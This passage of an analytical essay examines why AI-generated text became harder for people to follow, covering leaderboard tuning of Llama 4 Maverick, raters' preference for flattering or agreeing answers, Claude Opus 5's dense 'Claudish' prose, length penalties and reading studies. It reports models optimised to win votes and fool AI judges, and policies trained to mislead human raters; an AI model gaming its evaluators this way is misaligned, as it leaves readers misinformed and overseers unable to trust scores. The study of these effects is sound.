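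The people pressing those buttons had asked their own questions and had their own uses for the answers, so this feedback avoids the problem of raters who aren't the readers. But someone who presses thumbs-up on reading an answer doesn't yet know what will happen if they follow it, so their vote is different evidence from one cast after the outcome. Readers may even be worse judges than strangers in one way. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they may share any misconception in the prompt.

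### Models tuned for public votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena also write their own prompts and vote immediately. In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. LMArena, which runs the site, complained that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena then added the version that the public could download, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

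LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the customised version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Voters evidently liked something about them. Nobody checked which version left people better informed, so the case shows how far a developer can tune a model for votes but not what voters lost as a result.

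Meta could also choose among many candidates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the best score is applying best-of-n to whole models, and some of the winner's lead is luck. When the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. If the published margins on those scores are 95% intervals, luck alone would raise the top score among 27 equally good models by about 20 points. This is regressional Goodhart. It misleads people who consult the ranking, but it doesn't make any model's text worse.

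Training on the site's data is different, because it does change the text. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers to prompts from the site with a Llama model's, and their win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The models therefore got much better at the kind of answer that wins on Chatbot Arena, without scoring any higher on knowledge. The experiment doesn't show that human judges would have seen the same improvement, and MMLU doesn't measure whether the answers became clearer. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete with Meta's on the site.

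### Did raters teach models to "delve"?

Many people blame human feedback for the words that language models overuse. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama 3.2 model, from before and after post-training, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier version. For the verb "underscore", the figures were 124.9 and 4.3.

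To see whether raters would have encouraged this, they made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that post-training had made more common, and the other had few. They left out pairs with notorious words such as "delve", and recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. People chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

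A preference that small could still matter. In the simplified formula for sycophancy, with $\beta = 0.1$, it would make the odds of the favoured kind of text 2.6 times as high. But the evidence that the preference exists is weaker than the main statistical test suggests, because that test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% only one and a half standard errors above an even split.

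"Nuanced" is also a problem for the theory. Its use increased more than that of any other word, yet when the abstract with more favoured words contained "nuanced", people chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Perhaps they had come to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Post-training also includes steps besides preference training, and comparing the two Llama versions can't separate their effects. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) has the same difficulty. It argues that human feedback is probably the decisive cause of another habit, the emphatic "Not X. Y.", but acknowledges that this is an inference, since it didn't compare models before and after training on human feedback.

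If raters did cause the overuse, some readers would still have reason to complain. Most of the published criticism of these words comes from the Global North, and Juzek and Ward note that raters and readers may have different expectations of good English. Alternatively, raters skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality.

### Human raters and AI judges compared

One view is that AI judges mostly inherit their faults from people. Reward models are trained on human choices, and the language models used as judges have usually had preference training too. Claude 2's reward model favoured agreement much as people did. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat sycophancy as a property of human preferences, and see this as a reason to replace human raters with written rules or AI oversight.

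However, AI judges have also shown biases that people lack. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured length and flattery more than people did, and the GPT models in Heilig's study gave high marks to nonsense. In the studies by Pan and colleagues and by Whitehouse and colleagues, whatever raised the AI scores for optimised text had less effect, or none, on the human graders. Inheritance may explain where many of these biases start, but not why they are often stronger in AI judges.

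The two kinds of judge differ most in attention. An AI judge can take in a 5,000-token passage every time, while Wen and colleagues' raters could not have read it in three minutes. Of Juzek and Ward's 400 participants, 158 failed checks on whether they were reading at all. A text that tires a human rater will probably tire the reader too, so limited attention ought to make people better judges of legibility. But unless the instructions ask about clarity, a human rater may overlook difficulty that an AI judge doesn't have. The students who couldn't follow the tangled programs ran a few tests and approved them.

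AI judges know more than human judges about many subjects, particularly when the human is a crowd worker without reference material. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' study were least reliable on the hardest misconceptions, where readers most need help. But knowledge can also make a judge too generous, as when Mahmoud and colleagues' AI judges filled in claims missing from medical answers.

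Human and AI judges both lose little when they are wrong. Wen and colleagues paid people 3 dollars for a correct verdict on an argument and 1.50 dollars for an incorrect one. An AI judge loses nothing, whereas a patient who trusts the wrong explanation of a blood test may skip treatment. Taking the majority verdict of several raters removes some careless mistakes, but it doesn't remove a preference for answers that agree with the rater if most of them share it.

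People are much harder to optimise against directly. Liu and colleagues' longest runs tested more than a million responses on a judge that never changed, whereas Wen and colleagues trained their Chatbot Arena reward model on fewer than 40,000 human comparisons. Human raters would usually stop a trick that works only on AI judges, but they offer much less protection against text that is pleasant, persuasive and wrong. Wen and colleagues' policies misled people even though those people had not scored any of their output during training.

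An AI judge is easier to correct once someone has found the fault. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers, and a promise to give them, before each conversation. Best-of-n sampling then selected more truthful responses. OpenAI had no such way to change what its users liked and could only decide how much weight to give their votes.

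## Did training Claude to write for other models make it harder for people to follow?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and aimed it at everyday business use (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Users soon complained that they couldn't follow its writing. Two months later, an Anthropic engineer explained that the company had trained its recent models heavily on explanations meant for other models. This is the clearest public case of a developer linking hard-to-read text to an AI audience.

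### What users of Opus 5 reported

In *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that an unusually large number of people strongly disliked talking to the model, partly because of its "endless overly complex sentences". He thought the trend had begun with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. One user he quoted was in favour of Opus 5 "except I have no idea what it is talking about half the time". Mowshowitz had no trouble with it, and several of the people he quoted liked it a lot.

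Programmers on a discussion forum complained more specifically about dense sentences, constant metaphors, and labels that Claude had invented for things that already had names. Claude also cited private notes and earlier discussions that the user had never seen. Programmers write code comments to help the next reader, but Claude's comments often recorded its own passing thoughts, such as why it had just added a parameter. One user found almost three times as much comment as code in part of a hobby project.

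Another user was working with Claude to make a document more readable. Claude suggested starting with the overview as "the register-calibration piece", since that was "where the skimmability goal bites hardest". The user reworded this as a suggestion to rewrite the overview first and review it to set the expected style, because people most need to be able to skim that section. Claude's full advice was 59 words long, and the user's plainer version took 68 to say the same thing.

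These posts are anecdotes, and people who have no trouble following a model's answers rarely write about it. The posts also disagree about whether instructions fixed the problem. Some users got a clear answer by asking for a simple explanation, or by telling Claude to assume the reader knew nothing about the code. For them, Opus 5 could write plainly but didn't by default. Others reported that no instruction, however detailed, kept the comments under control.

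Opus 5 also wrote a lot. The blogger alexkras, in *Focus is the Main Feature*, called it extremely chatty and noted that Anthropic had released a "Concise" output style. Mowshowitz's review includes less anecdotal evidence from HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions. Opus 5 scored 73.4%, ahead of the 70.3% for Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model. When the scores were adjusted for length, Opus 5 fell behind, with 60% against 66% for Mythos 5. An answer can be both too long and too dense if it includes details the reader doesn't need and leaves out the explanations that would make those details intelligible.

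### An engineer's explanation

Jackson Kernion, who works on Claude's fine-tuning at Anthropic, explained on 23 September why Opus 4.6 had been the company's last model to write really well, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (ITHome). Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 the day before.

According to Kernion, Anthropic focused more on maths and code in the models after Opus 4.6. It also trained them heavily to write technical explanations for other AI models, which he considered the main cause of the odd dialect users call "Claudish". A language model has far more working memory than a person and picks up subtler cues, so it can follow much denser text. Kernion compared the result to a group of people who talk only to one another and develop a way of speaking outsiders find hard to understand.

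He traced the problem to the rewards used in reinforcement learning. Some rewards favour text that helps an AI model understand, while others favour text that people find easy to follow. The more a model is trained on maths and code, the more its developer has to reward short, readable explanations to compensate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an explanation earns a reward of 1 if its reader can then solve a problem, and 0 if not. Defining an unfamiliar term raises a person's chance of solving the problem from 50% to 90%, but a language model's chance is 95% with or without the definition. If people are the readers in training, the definition adds 0.4 to the average reward. If a language model is the reader, the definition adds nothing, and even slight pressure to be brief will remove it. The reward then omits legibility to people, like the omitted qualities in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's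 model, even though it measures the language model's understanding perfectly. Anthropic's rewards may work differently.

If Kernion is right, Claude's writing should have become harder to follow as this training increased, and users do say the decline began with the models after Opus 4.6. The problem should also be worst in text that models write for one another, such as plans, progress reports and code comments. The complaints fit this, but programmers spend much of their time reading such text and would notice faults there first.

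Mowshowitz had already made a similar guess in his review, speculating that Anthropic had focused Opus 5's training on work as a subagent, a model that takes a limited task from another model and reports back. He thought this had affected its personality and how it interacted with people. He noted that Claude Fable 5, a more expensive Anthropic model, annoyed the same users much less, but some users found Fable 5's writing just as convoluted.

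The most distinctive prediction is that a language model should understand Claude's dense explanations about as well as plain ones, while people should understand the dense ones less well. Testing this would require giving both versions to people and models and asking them the same questions. Complaints can't replace this test because they come only from people.

### Other possible causes

Coding rewards might have made Claude's writing harder to follow even without any AI reader, since they don't depend on the prose that accompanies the code. slhck (2026), writing a month before Opus 5 came out, suspected training on code edits in particular. When Claude revised a document, it began with old data instead of context and then refuted points it had never explained. Changing only the faulty lines is good practice in code, but in prose it can leave readers with corrections to an argument they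 haven't seen.

This explanation probably accounts for part of the problem, and Kernion himself mentions the emphasis on maths and code. But it doesn't explain why the prose became denser rather than worse in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is also a strong coding model, yet several users on the forum switched to it because they found it much easier to understand. Either coding rewards alone don't produce Claudish, or OpenAI did more to counteract their effect.

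Training on other models' text could also have spread the habit. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the data for Opus 5 included material generated by other models. If earlier versions of Claude wrote some of it, each generation could have learned the last one's quirks and added to them. In the hobby project with all the comments, Claude similarly told its subagents, after about 30 rounds of changes, to copy the "existing verbose comment style of the codebase", which it had started itself. Synthetic data can therefore pass on and strengthen a style, but something else must have made the text dense in the first place. This explanation also overlaps with Kernion's, since models may have written many of the technical explanations he blames.

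A third possible explanation is style tuning, in which people or AI judges repeatedly choose the sentence that sounds better. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (2026), the blogger cmart doubted this, arguing that authors have competed for readers for centuries without ending up with Claude's style. That isn't a strong objection, because a rater who compares two short answers doesn't have time to tire of Claude's tricks the way someone who reads it all day does. Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit, as the formula for sycophancy showed. But style tuning would better explain the short, punchy sentences and eye-catching phrases that cmart complained about than the references to notes that readers haven't seen.

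Those references suggest that Claude wasn't keeping track of what the user knew. Models such as Opus 5 reason in text that the user mostly doesn't see, and they also exchange text with subagents. Several users described Claude mentioning something as if they had already discussed it, and suspected that the discussion had taken place in its hidden reasoning. One warned that a spreadsheet meant for a supplier could end up containing a note about management's negotiating plans.

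An explanation like that would be clear to a reader who had seen the whole session, as another model often has. This makes it hard to tell whether training on explanations for models caused the failure. One test would be to show people the hidden material and see whether the text became easy to follow. The reference to a private note probably would, but "the register-calibration piece" would still be awkward because the phrase itself is difficult.

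Kernion's account deserves more weight than outsiders' guesses because he works on the training. But it is one employee's explanation after the fact, and he gave it just as his company was launching a model that was supposed to fix the problem. A convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the explanations for AI readers and one without, and have people read the output of both.

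### What changed in Opus 5.5

Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 was easier to understand, put key information earlier in its responses and followed writing instructions more closely (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026). An early tester at the software company Clio found the model's code comments "short and useful instead of long and prose-heavy". An engineer at the finance company Ramp said that Opus 5.5 fixed their biggest frustration with leading models, "verbose, hard-to-follow output" (Oberoi, *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks*, 2026).

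Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quoted a tester who found that model's responses "clearer and more concise" than those of Opus 4.8. Such praise is weak evidence because developers choose which testers to quote at a launch.

Kernion credited the improvement to a better balance of rewards and said he hadn't been so satisfied with a model's writing since Opus 4.6, though he did not claim that Opus 5.5 wrote better than Opus 4.6. The new model was also more capable than Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as a major step up that matches the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work. If its writing did become clearer, then a model can write more clearly without getting worse at coding. This fits Kernion's idea of a counterweight, but better data or different style tuning could have had the same effect.

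Two organisations measured the change in style. Arena (formerly LMArena) analysed answers the models gave on its site in August and September 2026 with high reasoning settings. IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026) reports the figures, with 10 of Arena's 12 measures moving in the direction Arena considers better. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles from before ChatGPT, on 9,974 matched topics. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports the results, and Clubic's *Les textes de Claude Opus 5.5 sont plus humains* adds some of the underlying numbers.

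| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena: em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Arena: semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Arena: average words per sentence | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Arena: average words per response | 453 | 481 |
| Graphite: difference from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Graphite: "mannered prose" score out of 100 | 16.75 | 10.57 |
| Graphite: words and phrases used at least twice as often as by people | 2,666 | 2,548 |

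The shorter sentences may come largely from changes in punctuation. Opus 5.5 used about 19 fewer em dashes and semicolons per 1,000 words than Opus 5, and wrote about 17 more sentences per 1,000 words. Replacing most of those marks with full stops would account for almost all of the change in sentence length without making any idea simpler. Some of the dashes probably became commas instead, so this can't be the exact explanation. Opus 5.5's responses also gave people more to read, averaging about 48 sentences compared with 37 for Opus 5. Arena's figures for Opus 5.5 come from its first few days of use, and people may have asked it different questions from those they asked Opus 5.

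Graphite's topics were the same for every model, so its comparison avoids that problem. It measured word use with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here $P$ is the frequency of each word in the model's articles, $Q$ is its frequency in the human articles, $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero if each word is as frequent in the model's articles as in the human ones. Claude's figure fell by 19% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, while OpenAI's rose by 8%, from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 for GPT-6 Astra.

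A score based on single words can't measure whether anyone understands the text. Shuffling the words in every article would leave the divergence unchanged. The forum users found GPT-5.6 Sol much clearer than Opus 5, even though Sol's vocabulary was further from that of human writers.

The score for mannered prose is closer to what users complained about, because it measures the use of metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Opus 5.5 scored 37% lower than Opus 5 but still about 1.6 times as high as the human articles, compared with 1.2 times for GPT-6 Astra. However, the judge was Opus 5 itself. It didn't know which model had written each article, and it rated Opus 5.5's prose as less mannered than its own, so it doesn't seem to have simply favoured its own style. It might still miss metaphors that make a human reader pause.

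Both organisations also measured the wrong kind of text for this question. Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite gave every model a single fixed prompt. The models wrote standalone articles, but users had complained mostly about comments and reports written during long coding sessions. The type of text matters, since Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words in Arena's data but only 2.9 in Graphite's articles. Evidence about how hard AI text is to read has to come from studies of language, such as *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which found that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers.

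Later complaints about Opus 5.5 were more about hedging than about being unable to follow it. Arena's data showed a sharp rise in words such as "perhaps" and "probably", according to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins "comme une IA"*. Horn (2026) objected in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that OpenAI and Anthropic models add caveats even when the right answer is a plain yes or no, and gave an example from Opus 5.5. Such hedges are useful only if the model uses them more when it has more reason for doubt.

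Others found Opus 5.5 condescending. micjm (2026), in *Opus 5.5 is the most condescending model*, took the final messages from about 3,000 contests between AI agents, removed the models' names and had a judge called Jev pick the more condescending side. Opus 5.5 came out as the most condescending of 12 models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol as the least. Some of this could be a side effect of clearer writing, because experts may feel talked down to when a model stops assuming its reader knows everything. The more condescending models also tended to do better in the contests' public votes (a correlation of 0.57), although with only 12 models that could be chance.

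## Does pressure to be correct and brief make AI writing harder to read?

Kernion attributes Claude's dense prose to Anthropic having trained its models to explain things to other models. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald argue that developers increasingly reward models for correct answers while limiting how much text they can use. Neither the reward nor the limit depends on whether a person can follow the text, so a model may drop words that people need, even if it was never trained to write for other models.

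They counted how often models use constructions that slow readers down, then trained a small model to be brief and measured how its grammar changed.

### Six constructions that slow readers

Earlier experiments on reading times, eye movements and brain responses had linked each of these constructions to extra effort.

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it slows readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | People read predictable words faster, and few have met "verified red" |
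| Long dependencies | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | The reader has to remember "guitar" for eight words before reaching its verb |
| Object relative clauses without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
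| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | The reader may take the word for a noun and have to reclassify it |
| Inanimate subjects with animate verbs | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect a living thing before "eat" and may have to reinterpret the sentence |

Most of these constructions save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and the noun stack "a horror movie soundtrack generator" is shorter than "a generator of soundtracks for horror movies". Predictable words carry little information, so a writer short of space would cut them first, leaving rarer combinations of words. Long dependencies are the exception, since separating a subject from its verb doesn't obviously save words.

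The counts also include many phrases that hardly anyone would stumble over, such as the paper's own examples "activities they care about" (an object relative clause) and "pooling independent judgments" (a noun used as a verb). A high count suggests that a text is hard to read, but it doesn't measure how hard. Readers may also get used to some of these constructions, as Physics arXiv Blog (2026) points out in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*. Familiarity should help more with odd word pairs than with long dependencies, which strain memory.

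### How often models use them

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and the open-weight GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small versions of Llama and Olmo at different stages of training. Twelve of the models chatted about ten everyday topics, such as getting a first dog, with a simulated user played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five real software projects and discussed them with a simulated owner. All 14 models together wrote 980 persuasive essays for seven school assignments.

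The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by US students on the same assignments. All nine larger models used rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with animate verbs, more often than people did. In chat, most of them also put grammatically linked words further apart and used more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that".

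The results on rare word pairs and inanimate subjects come from the student essays alone. The researchers had used the subtitles and StackExchange posts to decide which word pairs were rare, so those texts couldn't also serve as the human baseline. They didn't count inanimate subjects in those texts either. The students were in grades 6 to 12, and the models weren't told to write like students. An adult journalist would probably also use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old. Subtitles may also be a poor comparison for chat, because film dialogue is usually simpler than a written answer about whether to rent or buy a home.

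The second comparison used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which mostly preserves the meaning but replaces the wording with something more common. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the original model could have said the same thing without it. For almost all the larger models, rare word pairs became less frequent in every setting, and nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relatives without "that" mostly did too. Object relatives with "that" became more frequent, so the models seem to leave out the optional word. Dependencies mostly became shorter in chat and coding, but in the essays they stayed the same or became slightly longer.

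Translation would presumably also strip unusual phrasing from a good novelist's prose, so a drop doesn't by itself show a fault. But round-trip translation changed the wording of text from the small models (the Llama models and the base version of Olmo) much less, which suggests that it removes more rare phrasing from some texts than from others.

Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, also provides the study's most direct evidence of how the habit develops. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning version, Olmo Think, where they were as large as in the frontier models. This is consistent with reasoning training being responsible. But the three versions differ in more than their rewards, and because of a technical error, Olmo Think had different background instructions from the other models in chats and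 essays. The instruction-following version of Llama had also been through post-training but showed little of the effect, so post-training in general can't be the cause.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures (two of them for rare wording) in three settings. The 95% intervals didn't overlap in eight of these comparisons. This is better evidence of clearer writing than the drop in em dashes, because the constructions measured are known to be linked to reading effort and the comparisons included coding sessions, which users had complained about most. The results don't show what Anthropic changed.

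### Training a model to be brief

In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into single sentences. Most events had two correct versions that differed by one token, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The reward was

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, $f$ is 1 if it is properly formatted, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The length penalty, $\lambda$, sets the price of each token. Some runs also had a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, which kept the model close to its original wording. The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1, each with $\beta$ at 0 and at 0.04, and repeated every combination with three random seeds.

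If both versions are correct, the shorter one's reward is higher by $\lambda$ for each token it saves. The formula for sycophancy applies again, with brevity in place of agreement. When the shorter version saves one token, the best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of choosing it by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. If a model starts out choosing each version half the time and $\beta = 0.04$, a length penalty $\lambda$ of 0.01 would raise the shorter version's share to 56%, 0.03 would raise it to 68%, and 0.1 would raise it to 92%. Without the KL penalty, only the length of training limits the shift.

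The trained models behaved much as the formula suggests. With the KL penalty, the preference for shorter versions rose gradually. Without it, every length penalty above zero led the models to drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions they had trained on. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. A model that always drops it will also drop it before those words, where readers need it most.

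In the runs with neither penalty, where the only reward was for correct sentences, the models chose the shorter version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the seed. Rewarding correctness alone therefore let the wording drift in any direction, and the penalty on tokens pushed it towards brevity.

The habit spread to closely related phrases that the models hadn't trained on, such as "sure the door was locked" for "sure that the door was locked". But of four unrelated constructions, only the possessive shifted ("the old house's roof" for "the roof of the old house"), and only without the KL penalty. Passives and "in order to" did not change. The fourth test couldn't have shown much, because the original model already almost always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies".

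Training under a length penalty can therefore change a model's grammar without anyone asking for dense language. But this is far from enough to explain Claudish, because the experiment didn't test stacked nouns, nouns used as verbs or inanimate subjects, which account for much of what people find strange about it. Some of the shorter versions are also easy to read, since "gave his wife a gift" is no harder than "gave a gift to his wife".

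### Length penalties outside the laboratory

Researchers use length penalties on larger models, mainly to shorten the reasoning that comes before an answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. In *Leash* (2025), an adjustable penalty cut a model's average response to competition maths problems from 16,900 tokens to 6,200.

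A length penalty can also make a model leave out work it needs. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that a penalty of 0.005 per token cut a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to school maths problems from 78 tokens to 29, while its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The total reward still rose, because saving 49 tokens added about 0.25 and the lost accuracy subtracted only 0.18. Presumably few developers would keep such a setting, because they test for accuracy. They are less likely to notice a penalty that makes answers harder to read without making them less accurate.

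Dense reasoning matters to users only if the style carries over into the answers they read. Nobody has shown this happening in a frontier model. Sullivan and Koller (2026) show in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* how the reasoning itself can become hard to follow. Unlike training on fixed examples, a reward that checks only the final answer does not limit how far the reasoning can move from human language.

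They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school maths problems, either with verifiable rewards or by imitating worked solutions. Other small models tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. With Llama and Gemma, their guesses were less accurate when the reasoning came from models trained with verifiable rewards than from models trained by imitation. There was no real difference for Qwen, which could solve many of the problems before training. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different ways, much like the runs without either penalty in Clark and colleagues' experiment. All the readers were language models, so the results are only weak evidence about human readers.

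Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting this drift limits the reward a model can earn. Their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that almost never made the mistakes people make would count as having drifted very far, even if it wrote in plain English. They acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from changes in the answers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that capable models must become hard to read.

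### Padding and compression

This account seems to contradict the earlier evidence on AI judges. Training on their scores made medical answers up to four times as long, and human feedback has also tended to lengthen text. Clark and colleagues mention this and conclude that verifiable rewards are the more plausible source of compression. But developers add length penalties because reasoning gets too long without them, so verifiable rewards need some additional pressure to cause compression.

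Padding and compression can both happen because neither kind of reward counts the reader's effort. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model could explain Judith Miller's low anion gap in three ways, all of them correct:

| Version | Tokens | Points covered | Correctness minus 0.001 per token | Time she needs to understand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 3 | 0.96 | 60 seconds |
| Clear | 80 | 3 | 0.92 | 25 seconds |
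| Padded | 400 | 8 | 0.60 | 100 seconds |

The clear version would serve Miller best, but a judge that counts points chooses the padded version, and a reward for correctness that penalises each token favours the dense one. If a developer uses both rewards, the best strategy may be to make as many points as possible, each in as few words as possible, which produces a long answer made of dense sentences.

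Users likewise described Opus 5 as both extremely chatty and hard to follow. Three of Clark and colleagues' 45 coding sessions hit a limit on total text before reaching the planned number of turns, and all three were Opus 5's. A single sentence can also be both padded and dense. An online translator from Claudish to English, quoted by Sullivan and Koller, turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original makes the same point twice, in jargon.

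Human judges can also prefer different reports when they are given a list of facts to look for. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes research reports that the team entered in an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team's GLM-5 system, whose reports averaged 754 words, did better when people judged the reports as a whole, but GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports averaged 937 words, did better when people used such a list. The two rounds used different topics, only 17 and 25 of them, so the instructions may not explain the whole change. The team's own AI judges had also tended to prefer longer answers.

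### What happens when people read the text

Clark and colleagues didn't time or test any readers, and they had no access to the training of any frontier model. They base their case on earlier findings about how people read and new counts of what models write. Someone still needs to check whether people struggle to read these models' output.

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking data from people reading English, then used it to predict reading times for 496 news articles and for rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra, which they instructed to keep all the content. The rewrites were 2.7% shorter on average and used longer and less common words. Predicted time per word rose from 229.9 to 233.4 milliseconds, but predicted time for the whole article fell slightly, from 117.1 to 115.6 seconds.

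The more an article shrank, the more the time per word tended to rise. Some of this rise may occur because cutting short, quickly read words such as "that" and "of" raises the average time per word, even if none of the remaining words becomes harder to read. The predictions were also off by about 15 milliseconds per word when tested on real readers, several times the difference between the two kinds of article. Averaging over hundreds of articles reduces random errors, but not any systematic error specific to AI text. Taken at face value, the predictions imply that the rewrites would save a reader a second and a half in two minutes, which is little sign of a serious problem with legibility. However, rewriting a news story is an easy case because a journalist has already decided what the reader needs to know.

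Eye-tracking studies disagree. In Brown (2025), *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable*, twelve adults in Denmark paused for less time on passages that Microsoft's Copilot wrote in the style of famous Danish authors than on the originals. But *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) notes that studies of AI-generated news have generally found a higher mental load than for human writing. The human text used for comparison probably matters as much as the AI text, since Kierkegaard, one of the Danish authors, is harder to read than a news report. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026) steered a language model towards easier or harder text, and people's reading times and ratings changed accordingly, mostly because of the choice of words.

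The largest study of real use found no simple relationship between the features of AI answers and signs that users had difficulty with them. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that US users of ChatGPT and Gemini had agreed to share. They compared features of the answers with whether users then repeated or reworded an earlier request, or said that an answer had confused them.

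Longer answers were associated with fewer repeated requests. Each extra word multiplied the odds of a repeated request by about 0.997, so 100 extra words would lower them by roughly a quarter. Scores on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length, had no clear relationship with repeated requests. Answers that the formula rated as easier drew slightly more complaints of confusion, which is plausible because short words can still express a difficult idea. Shanahan on Literacy's *AI and Reading Comprehension* similarly notes that AI rewriting improves texts' readability scores without clearly making the texts easier to understand.

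Wang and colleagues measured information density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. Dropping "that" and stacking nouns both raise this ratio, so it overlaps with what Clark and colleagues counted. Density alone predicted neither sign of difficulty. In conversations about money, however, longer answers went with less confusion when density was low, perhaps because the extra words explained something, and with more confusion when density was high. This pattern would fit the idea that padding and compression do the most harm together, but it did not appear in the health conversations.

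The task often mattered more. Asking the AI to interpret one's own health data, as Miller did, roughly doubled the odds of a complaint about confusion, whereas simple lookups lowered them by about a third. The study also misses readers who give up quietly or misunderstand without noticing, and people may repeat a request because the answer was wrong rather than hard to follow. The result for length has a further problem, because the study averaged length over the whole conversation when nobody repeated a request, but only over the part before the repetition when someone did. If answers grow longer as a conversation continues, this would make long answers look more helpful than they are.

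The conversations took place between July and October 2025, and none were with Claude, so they can't be used to test complaints about models released the following summer. They do suggest that shorter answers, or answers with simpler words, aren't always easier for people.

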